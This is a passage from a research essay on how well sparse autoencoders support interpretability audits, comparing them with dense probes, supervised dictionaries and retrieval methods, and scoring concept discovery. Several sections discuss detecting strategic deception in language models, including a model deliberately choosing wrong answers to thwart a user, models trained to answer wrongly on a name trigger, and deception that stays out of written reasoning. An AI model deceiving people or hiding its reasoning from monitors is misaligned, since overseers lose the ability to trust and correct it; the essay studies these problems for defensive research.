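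### What the probing experiments were meant to test

The premise that SAEs are for discovery leaves out other hopes that drove much of the research. In the exchange that Marks copied, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the harmful-intent study, recalled that researchers had wanted SAEs to find things nobody anticipated, represent them crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely. Nanda still thought discovery was promising but considered it a weaker claim on its own, and he described the experiment as a test of the other hopes.

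Smith and colleagues chose their task with this in mind, wanting an objective score, a problem that mattered to people outside interpretability, and a setting in which SAEs might have an advantage. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with ambitious goals. They would have taken even a score close to the dense probe's as a good sign, as long as the SAE was doing something different from the probe.

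The size of the gap mattered to Nanda, who would have been happy with a slightly lower score from the SAEs. Nanda took the large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor. The team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment. Nanda's pessimism also came from failed attempts to use SAEs for other tasks, known defects such as missing features, and the small number of convincing successes outside discovery.

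Smith and colleagues considered four possible causes for the poor results on unfamiliar jailbreaks and suspected a mixture of them. The causes have different implications for SAEs.

| Possible cause | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE could fail when the probe reads only a few latents |
| The SAE has learned the relevant concepts imprecisely | Better training might help |
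| The SAE has no latents for some of the relevant concepts | Better training might help |
| The SAE represents misleading cues as well as it represents the relevant concepts | Removing the latents for misleading cues might help |

Researchers also disagree about how much of interpretability's value lies in discovery. Marks estimated that only about 35% of it comes from finding unanticipated problems, and expected more to come from cases where the concern is known but no data isolate it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could fully accept their distinction and still see little reason to invest in SAEs.

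### How a perfect SAE could lose

Marks doubted that the experiment had tested the wider hopes. Marks thought that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, probes on a few of those latents might not generalise much better than dense probes. In Marks's view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and that hypothesis could be false however good the SAE was.

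Demian Till gave more specific reasons in a comment on Kantamneni and Engels' post. Till imagined an ideal SAE that has no reconstruction error and whose latents have clear meanings and cover every feature the model represents at a layer. This SAE could still lose to a dense method if the model represents the target concept more clearly at another layer, or doesn't represent it as a direction at any layer. In either case, the dense method could still detect the concept by combining many weak clues. The ideal SAE could also lose if the concept is made up of many smaller ones and the probe can read only a few latents.

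The limit on latents can have a large effect. Suppose that harmful prompts come in 55 equally common kinds, and an ideal SAE has one latent for each kind, active on every prompt of that kind and on no others. A probe on 16 latents recognises 16/55, or 29%, of the harmful prompts, and gives the remaining 71% the same score of zero as the harmless ones. Ties count for half, so its AUC is

0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65

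A dense probe that adds up all 55 directions could have an AUC close to 1, and so could a probe on all 55 latents. The low score would come entirely from limiting the probe to 16 latents.

This defence covers only some of the results. Kantamneni and Engels also tested probes on 128 latents. Smith and colleagues' dense probe on reconstructions had no limit on latents, yet did worse than the ordinary dense probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. With Till's ideal SAE, the two probes would have had identical inputs and therefore identical scores, so this part of the gap is due to a fault in the SAEs. Some of the missing information may have survived in the latents and been lost only in the decoder. A dense probe on all the latents could have tested this.

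Till also thought it unfair to use the same layer for all 113 tasks, and proposed letting every method choose from several layers. One reply accepted that the fixed layer somewhat favoured dense probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. Another reply conceded that the results were "not very important" to anyone who only ever wanted SAEs for unsupervised discovery. Its author had hoped for broader uses and still counted the results against SAEs. The results were consistent with SAEs faithfully capturing the model's concepts, it said, but SAEs are much less useful in practice if those aren't the concepts people want.

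Marks did think that defeats by simple baselines were informative, though more about interpretability as a whole than about SAEs. If a method that involves no interpretability does a job well, there is less need for interpretability of any kind. Marks counted dense probes as such a method when researchers use them purely as classifiers. Marks also accepted one kind of probing experiment as fair, in which a person chooses the classifier's input latents based on their understanding of what the latents mean. The result would then depend partly on those meanings, which it does not when researchers choose latents by their scores on labelled examples.

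### Supervised dictionaries as a ceiling

Researchers can also use labels to build a dictionary of directions for a particular task, as Makelov and colleagues proposed. They treat this dictionary's performance as a "skyline", an estimate of the best any dictionary could do, and measure how close an SAE comes to it.

Their main example is a small language model, GPT-2 Small, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research on this task had identified three relevant facts about each sentence: who receives the object, whose name appears twice, and which of the two names comes first. Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction for each possible value of each fact. For a recipient called Mary, the direction is

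u = mean(x when the recipient is Mary) − mean(x over all sentences)

The supervised dictionary rebuilds an activation by adding three of these directions, one for each fact, to the overall average activation. Like an SAE, it expresses the activation as a sum of a few directions, so the same tests work for both. In one test, the researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and measure how far the model still scores "Mary" above "John". In another, they edit the activations to change one of the facts and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

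With its original activations, the model's preference for the right name averages about 3.3, measured as a difference in log-probabilities. If that preference fell to a hypothetical 3.0 with the supervised dictionary's reconstructions and 2.4 with an SAE's, the SAE would keep 73% of the original preference but 80% of what the supervised dictionary kept. The first 0.3 of the loss would not be specific to the SAE, because a dictionary built with full knowledge of the task would lose that much too.

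Makelov and colleagues found interpretable latents for the task both in SAEs trained on the task's sentences and in those trained on general text. Some of the SAEs trained on the task's sentences could edit the facts about as effectively as the supervised dictionary. The replacement and editing tests don't require an SAE's directions to match the supervised ones, so an SAE that divides the task up differently can still do well. This partly answers the worry about forcing human concepts on a model.

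In AxBench, the latents chosen with labels came close to the best supervised method, so the dictionaries must have contained useful detectors for most of the concepts. But AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of these same latents, so we should expect at least this much. An auditor without labels has to choose latents by their descriptions, so the much lower score of latents chosen that way matters more to such an auditor.

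A better supervised method can raise a supervised score, so the score isn't a strict upper limit. Computing it also requires knowing which facts matter. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of facts was crucial, and took theirs from a detailed earlier study of the same task. They also warn that the work grows with the complexity of the task and the number of facts. The method therefore still tests known concepts, and doesn't estimate what an auditor would find without already knowing which facts matter.

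### Discovery, detection and the quality of the dictionary

Detection tasks are unfair tests of discovery because they never require a method to produce a concept. This limits what we can conclude about both methods when a dense probe outperforms an SAE. A dense probe can't be trained without labels of some kind, so its high AUC is no evidence that it would have suggested the right concept to an auditor.

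Known-concept tasks are fair tests of detection. A team that wants to block harmful requests already knows what it is looking for and should use whichever classifier works best, regardless of what SAEs were designed to do. An SAE that captured the model's own concept of harm would not help this team, because the filter has to follow the team's definition.

Detection tasks also provide indirect evidence about a dictionary's quality, so the objection's conclusion goes too far. If even the best latents, chosen with labels, detect a concept poorly, the SAE may lack a latent for it, in which case an auditor could not find it by reading descriptions. The evidence is indirect because the concept might instead be spread over many latents or be clearer at another layer. Chanin's audit supports using probing scores to tell good dictionaries from much worse ones, but not to rank similar designs. Researchers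 can narrow down the cause of a low score by repeating the test with more latents, at other layers and on the reconstruction. If the score stays low with many latents and on the reconstruction, while a dense probe on the original activation does well, the dictionary has probably lost the concept, which would hurt discovery too.

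## What an auditor does not know

The objection to detection tasks assumes that an auditor looking for unanticipated problems has no labels. Some audits do have labels, and the others lack them for different reasons. This section distinguishes four situations because the auditor can start with different methods in each.

An auditor may be able to name the concept and have labelled examples of it. Peng and colleagues mention existing audits of whether race and gender affect language models' hiring decisions. An auditor who submits each application twice, changing only the applicant's gender, knows every label because they assigned it. Comparing the decisions may show whether gender affects them, so the auditor may not need to examine the model's activations.

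Sometimes the auditor can name the concept, but no available examples isolate it. One such concept is strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Safety researchers have worried about it for years, so it is hardly unanticipated. But a model that writes something false may be mistaken, playing a part or repeating a habit from training, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

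A concept can also be familiar without anyone suspecting that it matters. Companies train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of replies. Peng and colleagues describe an audit in which Movva and colleagues used an SAE to find what predicted these choices. Toxic replies tended to win, and replies that emphasised environmental sustainability tended to lose. An auditor could easily have labelled replies for sustainability, but only after thinking to check for it.

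Finally, there may be no word for the concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised top players. The program may have recognised some general pattern on the board, but people still don't know what it was. An auditor checking that day whether the move was a blunder could not have asked for labelled examples of the pattern or spotted its name on a list.

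| What the auditor has | Example | What can start work |
|---|---|---|
| A name and labelled examples | Does gender affect a model's hiring decisions? | Dense probes, SAE probes, direct comparison of the decisions |
| A name, but no examples that isolate the concept | Is a model strategically deceiving its developers? | Methods that need only a name, such as a prompt or a search through latents' descriptions |
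| No suspicion that a familiar concept matters | What do people reward in a chatbot's replies? | Methods that output concepts, such as an SAE with descriptions, or a person or language model reading the data |
| No word for the concept | Why did AlphaGo play move 37? | Unsupervised methods, if somebody can learn the concept from examples |

So some real audits do have labels. An audit can also move from one row to another partway through. Once somebody notices that sustainability predicts the raters' choices, the concept has a name and labels are easy to get. Before then, the auditor could train a dense probe to predict the choices, which are outcome labels, but would have no explanation of its weights.

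### Familiar concepts that nobody suspects

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" mainly for familiar concepts whose relevance nobody suspects, such as surprise in a headline, the example in their definition. They also treat a concept as something natural language can describe, which leaves little room for concepts people can't describe.

Their examples fit this reading. The latents they list from news headlines have descriptions such as climate change, economic inequality and cats. Those from US Congress speeches include postal reform and people named Katie or Kathryn. Anybody could have named these concepts, but there was no way to know in advance which of them would predict clicks or a speaker's party.

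Most of the evidence that SAEs can "discover unknown concepts" is about picking a familiar concept out of a very long list, rather than adding to the concepts people have. That is still worth doing, since an auditor can't test every concept in the language one by one. But a person or a language model might think of a familiar concept too, so SAEs have more competitors than the phrase suggests.

Suppose an auditor asks a language model for 200 qualities that might lead people to prefer one reply to another. The auditor can test sustainability without an SAE if it is on the list, but the SAE has added something if it is not. Peng and colleagues discuss a related case, concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from a list of concepts fixed in advance. They count the concepts as known beforehand even when a language model proposes the list. For the auditor, though, a language model's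 list and an SAE's list serve the same purpose, since neither requires the auditor to think of the answer.

Peng and colleagues consider precision a strength of SAEs. One latent from the Congress dataset responds to criticism of Congress for inaction, which is more specific than most people would guess. The 2025 detection tasks did not test whether this precision makes SAE lists better in practice.

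### Concepts without a word

Automatic descriptions of latents use existing words, so it is unclear how well they can convey a concept that has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words for machine concepts. They concede that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but object that a concept without a short name is awkward to refer to and to combine with others.

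This matters less to an auditor, who may need to understand the concept only once. In one example Peng and colleagues discuss, a language model was adding 36 and 59, and a unit for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50 was active. English has no word for such sums, but that description is clear enough.

A more serious worry is that the describing model will use a familiar word that only nearly fits. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the model is prompted for a short description of what a latent's excerpts have in common, which leaves no room for a concept that takes a paragraph to explain. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give the example of the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI researchers named in 2017 because it tracked sentiment reasonably well. The name makes it easy to forget that what the unit tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

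Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model can explain a word that it has learned only from examples. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and trained only the vector that represents the word at the model's input. After training, a request for an answer of the new kind produced, for example, flattery or a single sentence. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant and put its explanation into the prompt in place of the word. They scored the result as

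share of gap closed = (score with the explanation − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

On average across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap, the model's long explanations closed 83%, and its best one-word synonyms closed 39%. For one of the simplest concepts, frequent use of the word "like", the long explanations closed only 32% of the gap, while the new word closed 103%.

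Some explanations worked on models but would have misled a person. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. An auditor who read "lack" in a list of latents would be unlikely to think of brevity. Because people chose all seven concepts, the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would work for a concept that people don't have, but it does give a reason to test a description by its effects before trusting it.

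Examples can sometimes convey what a description can't. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used an unsupervised method to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied the concepts through example positions and parts of the program's search, and all four improved on their baseline performance. The sample was small and unusual, and most auditors will not know a model's subject as well as these players know chess. But the result is a good reason to show auditors the texts that activate a latent as well as its description.

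### Named concepts that the data do not isolate

Marks estimated that unanticipated problems account for about 35% of interpretability's value, but this was a rough personal figure, not a calculation. Marks expects more value from cases where no available data isolate what a model is computing. For example, a model might report its estimate of the correct answer, or its estimate of what the user believes. These two policies give the same answers whenever the user is right.

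In a later essay, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks gives a more everyday example. Suppose a team trains a classifier to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, but every X-ray with pneumonia comes from hospital A and every X-ray without it comes from hospital B. The classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart instead. The team may suspect this immediately but have no easy way to fix it, since collecting better data might require moving sick patients between hospitals.

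More labels of the same kind would not help the auditor. In the training data, the X-rays that show pneumonia are exactly the ones from hospital A, so a probe has the same loss whether it is meant to detect pneumonia or hospital A. A dense probe for one concept is therefore a dense probe for the other. An SAE probe has the same problem if the auditor uses the labels to choose its latents. The auditor needs another way to separate the two concepts, and Marks proposes having a person judge what each latent means.

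The detection tasks of 2025 mostly avoided this situation by supplying labels that isolated the concept. AxBench came closest to it when it gave the plain SAE and the prompted language model only a description, and the prompted model did much better.

### SHIFT and the Bias in Bios dataset

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

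The researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then looked for the latents that affected it most. For a biography x with the correct profession y, they measured the loss m(x) = −log C(y | x), where C(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to y. The effect of latent i is

effectᵢ = m(x with zᵢ set to 0) − m(x)

Suppose the classifier gives the right profession a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6 when the latent is off. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.4 and the classifier relies on this latent. Computing the effect separately for every latent would be slow, so the researchers estimated it from gradients.

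This left 67 latents. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words the model became more or less likely to produce without it. They set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same confounded biographies with those latents still at zero.

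| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of about 50% for gender means the classifier's output no longer depends on gender. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced data, though slightly worse in its worst group. The researchers also used labels from the balanced set to choose which 55 latents to remove. Overall accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%, so human judgement worked at least as well as labels here. They could not repeat the experiment with the model's own neurons because hardly any were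 interpretable.

The experiment is good evidence that a person can use an SAE to remove a concept without labels that isolate it, but weak evidence that an SAE can help someone discover one, since the people judging the latents had arranged the confound and knew to expect gender. Marks doesn't claim otherwise, and is unsure whether interpretability is useful for finding such a correlation. Marks was impressed that SHIFT could remove the correlation once somebody knew about it.

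Knowing what to look for can make a large difference. *FIND* (2020) had crowdworkers inspect the features of text classifiers and disabled features based on their answers. This reduced gender bias in a biography classifier but increased it in two abusive-language classifiers, where many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered. The researchers then told one annotator to disable every feature that involved gender words, an average of 18 out of 30, and bias fell on most measures.

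Later versions of SHIFT also rely on the name of the unwanted concept, and sometimes on labels for it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model or a probe trained to predict gender. The probe needs the labels that are unavailable in Marks's situation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a faster method that uses fewer latents, but people still pick out the gender-related latents.

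### Deleting the gendered words

Gender can be removed from these biographies without an SAE. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler approach, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the confounded biographies before training. A linear probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M then reached 93.7% accuracy for profession and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

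The tie depends on the choice of layer. On layer 4, which the original experiment used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. An auditor with only the confounded biographies would have had no balanced test set to show that layer 1 was better. Still, 86.5% is far above the original classifier's 61.9%.

The post also reports tests of where SHIFT's improvement came from. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to an SAE placed directly after the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. SHIFT may therefore have worked largely by indirectly deleting gendered words.

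Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones, but did not think this undermined the case for using interpretability when no data isolate a concept. That seems right, because word deletion only works for concepts that a short list of words can capture. No such list exists for sycophancy, and the method can't be applied to X-rays because they contain no words. But the experiment can't show that SHIFT would succeed in those cases. One commenter under the post pointed out that SHIFT might also expose a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas somebody has to know about gender before deleting gendered words.

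The post proposes harder tests, such as using SHIFT to improve a deception probe or to make a chatbot less sycophantic by removing irrelevant latents from its reward model (the model that scores replies during training).

### Creating the missing data

An auditor who lacks the right data can often create them. Someone replying to Marks made this point, doubting that the problem would arise in practice if a team put as much effort into data as it would otherwise put into interpretability. In a later essay, Marks concedes much of this and recommends that people outside research usually try to get better data first, since that is often simpler than interpretability.

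Bias in Bios supports the reply. The dataset already contains male nurses and female professors, and the researchers deliberately left them out of training. Without those examples, an auditor could still have swapped the pronouns in the existing biographies or had a language model write new ones.

Deception is much harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found that when a model is put in a situation that calls for a lie, its replies are difficult to label. One prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own straight posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. When the researchers asked several Google models about the benchmark's prompts, all except Gemma judged most groups of them much less plausible than prompts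 from real users. A probe trained on such replies might learn to detect fiction instead of deception.

In another test, the user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help them make a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it was probably not trying to deceive anyone. It is also unclear whether models trained to behave deceptively are really being deceptive, since a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be responding to the name.

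More effort would produce more transcripts like these, but not necessarily better labels, because the right label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also consider taking labels from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They think this is sound for current models, but it would label deception as honest whenever the deception doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

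Such cases limit the reply to Marks, but they also limit SAEs. An auditor could find a latent described as "deception" and start work without labels. But to check that the latent tracks strategic deception and not fiction, the auditor would need the same examples that nobody can confidently label.

### When a language model writes the labels

Labels are now easy to produce for concepts that a reader can recognise in a text. For each concept, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had a strong language model answer 700 questions three times each in the required manner, which gave them 2,100 training examples. The answers it wrote to be flattering averaged 8.5 on a ten-point flattery scale, compared with 1.6 for Gemma's usual answers. Wu and colleagues built the 500-concept sets in AxBench in much the same way.

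A probe trained on synthetic labels learns the concept as the model that wrote the texts portrays it. A few obvious words may also be enough to identify the concept in these texts, as the success of word counts on AxBench suggests. Synthetic labels work best when a reader can check them against the text. A reader can do this for flattery, but can't tell from an answer whether the model that wrote it meant to deceive.

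Even so, the complaint that detection tasks are unrealistic because auditors have no labels is weaker when labels are easy to get. A team that suspects flattery can have thousands of labelled examples soon after naming it, and a dense probe trained on them is then a realistic alternative to an SAE. The complaint still holds when the concept is familiar but nobody suspects it, because an auditor who has not thought of flattery does not know to label it.

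Supervised methods can also compete at discovery if a language model generates their labels. An auditor could have the model propose 10,000 concepts and write 144 texts for each, as many as AxBench used for training. From those 1.44 million texts, the auditor could compute a DiffMean direction for every concept. This would produce a dictionary much like an SAE's, but with every direction named from the start. The auditor would not have to know which concept mattered, but the dictionary could contain only concepts that the language model had proposed. An SAE can include others, if it has learned them and their descriptions are good enough for an auditor to recognise them. A test comparing the coverage of the two dictionaries would have to withhold the target concept from both.

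## Scoring discovery by withholding existing labels

Researchers can turn any labelled dataset into a discovery test by hiding the labels while the method produces a list of concepts, then counting how many of the labelled concepts are on the list. The labels give the researchers an answer key, which nobody has in a search for something truly new. The test resembles an audit only while the labels stay hidden, because an auditor would not have labels to help pick out the right latents.

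### Existence, search and recognition

An auditor who reads an SAE's latents will find a hidden concept only if three steps succeed:

1. Existence: the dictionary contains a latent that tracks the concept.
2. Search: a ranking made without labels puts this latent among those the auditor reads.
3. Recognition: the auditor works out what the latent tracks, from its description or from the texts that activate it.

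Any of these can fail even when the others would have worked. An SAE may have an excellent latent for environmental sustainability that ranks 9,000th. Even if it ranks fifth, the auditor may mistake it for a latent about farming.

The search budget is whatever the auditor may spend before answering, such as 50 latents or a day of work. Three fractions then describe the auditor's list:

coverage = hidden concepts on the list / all hidden concepts

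precision = correct entries / all entries

redundancy = entries that repeat an earlier one / all entries after the first

Coverage is hard to interpret without knowing the search budget, because an auditor with unlimited time could read the whole dictionary. Precision falls with every false alarm, but it can also fall unfairly when an entry is a real concept that matches none of the hidden labels, because annotators rarely label everything.

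In a hypothetical example, a dataset has 10 hidden concepts, and an SAE with 16,384 latents has a matching latent for 8 of them. An auditor ranks the latents without labels and reads the top 50. These include the matching latents for 3 of the concepts, and the auditor describes 2 of the 3 correctly.

| Step | Concepts remaining | Share of all 10 | Share that got through this step |
|---|---|---|---|
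| Existence | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Search | 3 | 30% | 38% |
| Recognition | 2 | 20% | 67% |

The coverage is 8/10 × 3/8 × 2/3 = 2/10, or 20%. Suppose the auditor's list has 20 entries, of which 2 are correct and 4 repeat earlier ones. The precision is then 2/20, or 10%, and the redundancy is 4/19, or 21%.

The final coverage alone would not show which step most needs improvement. If the other two rates stayed the same, a dictionary with a latent for every concept would raise coverage only to 25%, while a perfect ranking would raise it to 53%. Yet the ranking is already much better than chance, since 50 latents picked at random would include only 0.02 of the 8 matching ones on average. The auditor could skip the ranking and read the entire dictionary, but at one minute per latent this would take 273 hours.

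### Matching latents to hidden classes

Some tests skip the search. For each hidden concept c, the researchers compare every latent with the hidden labels and keep the best match:

score(c) = maxᵢ m(zᵢ, c)

Here m measures how well the values of latent i match the labels for c. In the invented example, this procedure would find all 8 matching latents and give a coverage of 80%. An auditor can't compute the maximum without the labels, and an auditor who had them would already know the concepts. The score also doesn't depend on how the latents are ranked or described, so it measures only whether matching latents exist.

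Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a test of this kind on photographs. They divided each photograph into 256 patches and recorded the vision model DINOv3's activation for each patch. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 100 million patches from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The hidden concepts came from another collection, ADE20K, whose labels assign parts of each image to 151 classes such as "person" and "toilet". The researchers used neither the ADE20K photographs nor their labels in training.

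After training, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each latent for each class and kept the latent with the lowest loss. They also used the ADE20K labels to choose which layer and which trained SAE to report. They made these choices on one set of photographs and measured the results on another, using four scores:

- Probe R is 1 − L/L₀, where L is the loss of the regression on the chosen latent and L₀ is the loss of a prediction based only on how common the class is. It is 0 if the latent is no help and 1 if it predicts the class perfectly.
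- Average precision rewards a latent for ranking the patches of a class above other patches. If a class has two patches and the latent ranks them first and third, the precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, which gives an average of 0.83.
- Purity is the share of a latent's 16 most strongly activating patches that have the same label.
- Coverage is the share of classes for which some latent has an average precision of at least 0.3.

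The baselines also learned from ImageNet without labels. K-means grouped similar activations into 16,384 clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA) found the directions along which the activations vary most, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) rebuilt each activation by adding learned directions, without subtracting any.

| Method | Probe R | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
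|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| SAE with a ReLU encoder | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| SAE with a TopK encoder and nested dictionaries | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

The ReLU SAE covered about 40 of the 151 classes, compared with 12 for PCA, 12 for SemiNMF and 4 for k-means. The best SAE, which was also trained to reconstruct the activations from shortened versions of its dictionary, covered 87. The k-means clusters had the highest purity, probably because the algorithm split large classes into many small clusters. A cluster that contains only "road" patches is perfectly pure, even if it contains just a twentieth of them.

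The PCA in the table had 256 components and the SAEs had 64 times as many latents, so the SAEs had more chances to match a class. Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, since k-means had as many clusters as the SAEs had latents and covered the fewest classes. But Beattie and colleagues did not include a random dictionary of the same size, which would have shown how many classes an SAE can cover just by having many latents.

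Whether an SAE has a latent for a concept also depends on the model that supplies the activations. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another vision model, Perception Encoder, the same kind of SAE covered only about 14 classes. An SAE can't have a latent for a concept that the model doesn't represent, so low coverage is not always caused by a flaw in the SAE.

In a smaller experiment on butterflies, Beattie and colleagues did test search and recognition, but they ranked the latents with species labels, which are outcome labels. An expert among them examined the top five latents for each of three pairs of lookalike subspecies and judged that 60% to 100% matched known distinguishing traits. The researchers treat all these experiments as checks on the method and leave the discovery of unknown traits to future work.

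### Why rare concepts go missing

An auditor may be looking for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, and SAEs seem to be worst at finding rare concepts. Beattie and colleagues also trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and compared the latents with hidden labels for ten body parts. Coverage was 70%, and the SAE matched common parts much better than rare ones.

The training loss gives a reason to expect this. If a concept appears in a share p of activations and adds a vector of length c to each, leaving it out raises the average squared reconstruction error by roughly p × c². When two concepts have equally long vectors, omitting the one that appears in one activation out of 100,000 adds a thousandth as much error as omitting the one that appears in one out of 100. An SAE limited to a few active latents will therefore tend to use them for common concepts.

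Korznikov and colleagues measured the effect with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200. The most common features appeared in about one in 16 activations, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. A feature counted as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

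All four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, and one of the others recovered 3.

These activations were much simpler than a language model's, and their features appeared independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues also found no comparable advantage for TopK on real activations. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a real audit, but the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts in them.

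A test that averages over hidden concepts can conceal this weakness. If an SAE covers all 80 common concepts on a list and none of the 20 rare ones, its coverage is 80%. An auditor who cares about rare failures needs coverage of rare concepts reported separately.

### Ranking and reading the latents

Large dictionaries make the search step unavoidable. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports that its SAEs had too many latents to inspect exhaustively. The researchers mainly searched by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at the latents it activated most. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the top five latents included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. This works well for an auditor who already has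 a concept in mind, but in a discovery test, the auditor would need to know the answer to write such a prompt.

The ranking rule in a discovery test can't mention the target. One such rule favours latents that are strongly active on the text in question and rarely active elsewhere:

rank score of latent i = zᵢ × log(1/fᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the latent's value on the text and fᵢ is the share of all tokens on which it is active. A latent with a value of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores 3.5. A latent with a value of 2 that is active on one token out of 1,000 scores 13.8, so the auditor would read it first. The rule suits finding a text's subject, but a concept that is weakly present, or present in nearly every text, would rank low.

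Recognition is hard to score because there is usually no correct description to compare against. According to *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automatic interpretation, different describing systems often contradict each other about the same latent, and researchers typically check only about a hundred latents by hand. Hidden labels could help. Once researchers have matched a latent to the class "toilet", they can give an auditor the patches that activate it most strongly and see whether the auditor names the class. The ADE20K test did not include this step.

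People can usually see that a latent's examples have something in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a person tried to pick out the one excerpt that did not belong among excerpts that activated a latent. Accuracy averaged 65% across 56 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, and rose to 78% on the strongest activations. Recognition also requires the auditor to identify what the examples share.

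A good description can also mislead an auditor about where a concept appears. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested automatically described latents on English sentences, rewordings of those sentences, and Serbian translations. Latents whose descriptions concerned a sentence's content missed the same meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and the descriptions did not indicate this. An auditor who relied on them could wrongly conclude that a problem was absent from Serbian conversations.

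### Searching stored activations without a dictionary

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) came closer to testing the whole process, because each method had to output a list of concepts in words. The paper's method, HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), gives a language model a searchable store of 26 million Gemma-2-9B activations from about 3,900 documents. Each activation is stored with the text around the token that produced it. HARP does not use an SAE.

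The language model, GPT-4o mini, acts as an agent that chooses which operations to run. It receives an activation a from a passage it can't read, and its instructions tell it to work as follows:

1. Find the stored activations most similar to a, and read the text around them.
2. Identify a theme that several of these texts share, such as music.
3. Average the activations of the texts that fit the theme, subtract an average of others if that helps to isolate it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u.
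4. Remove the direction from the original activation: a′ = a − (u·a)u.
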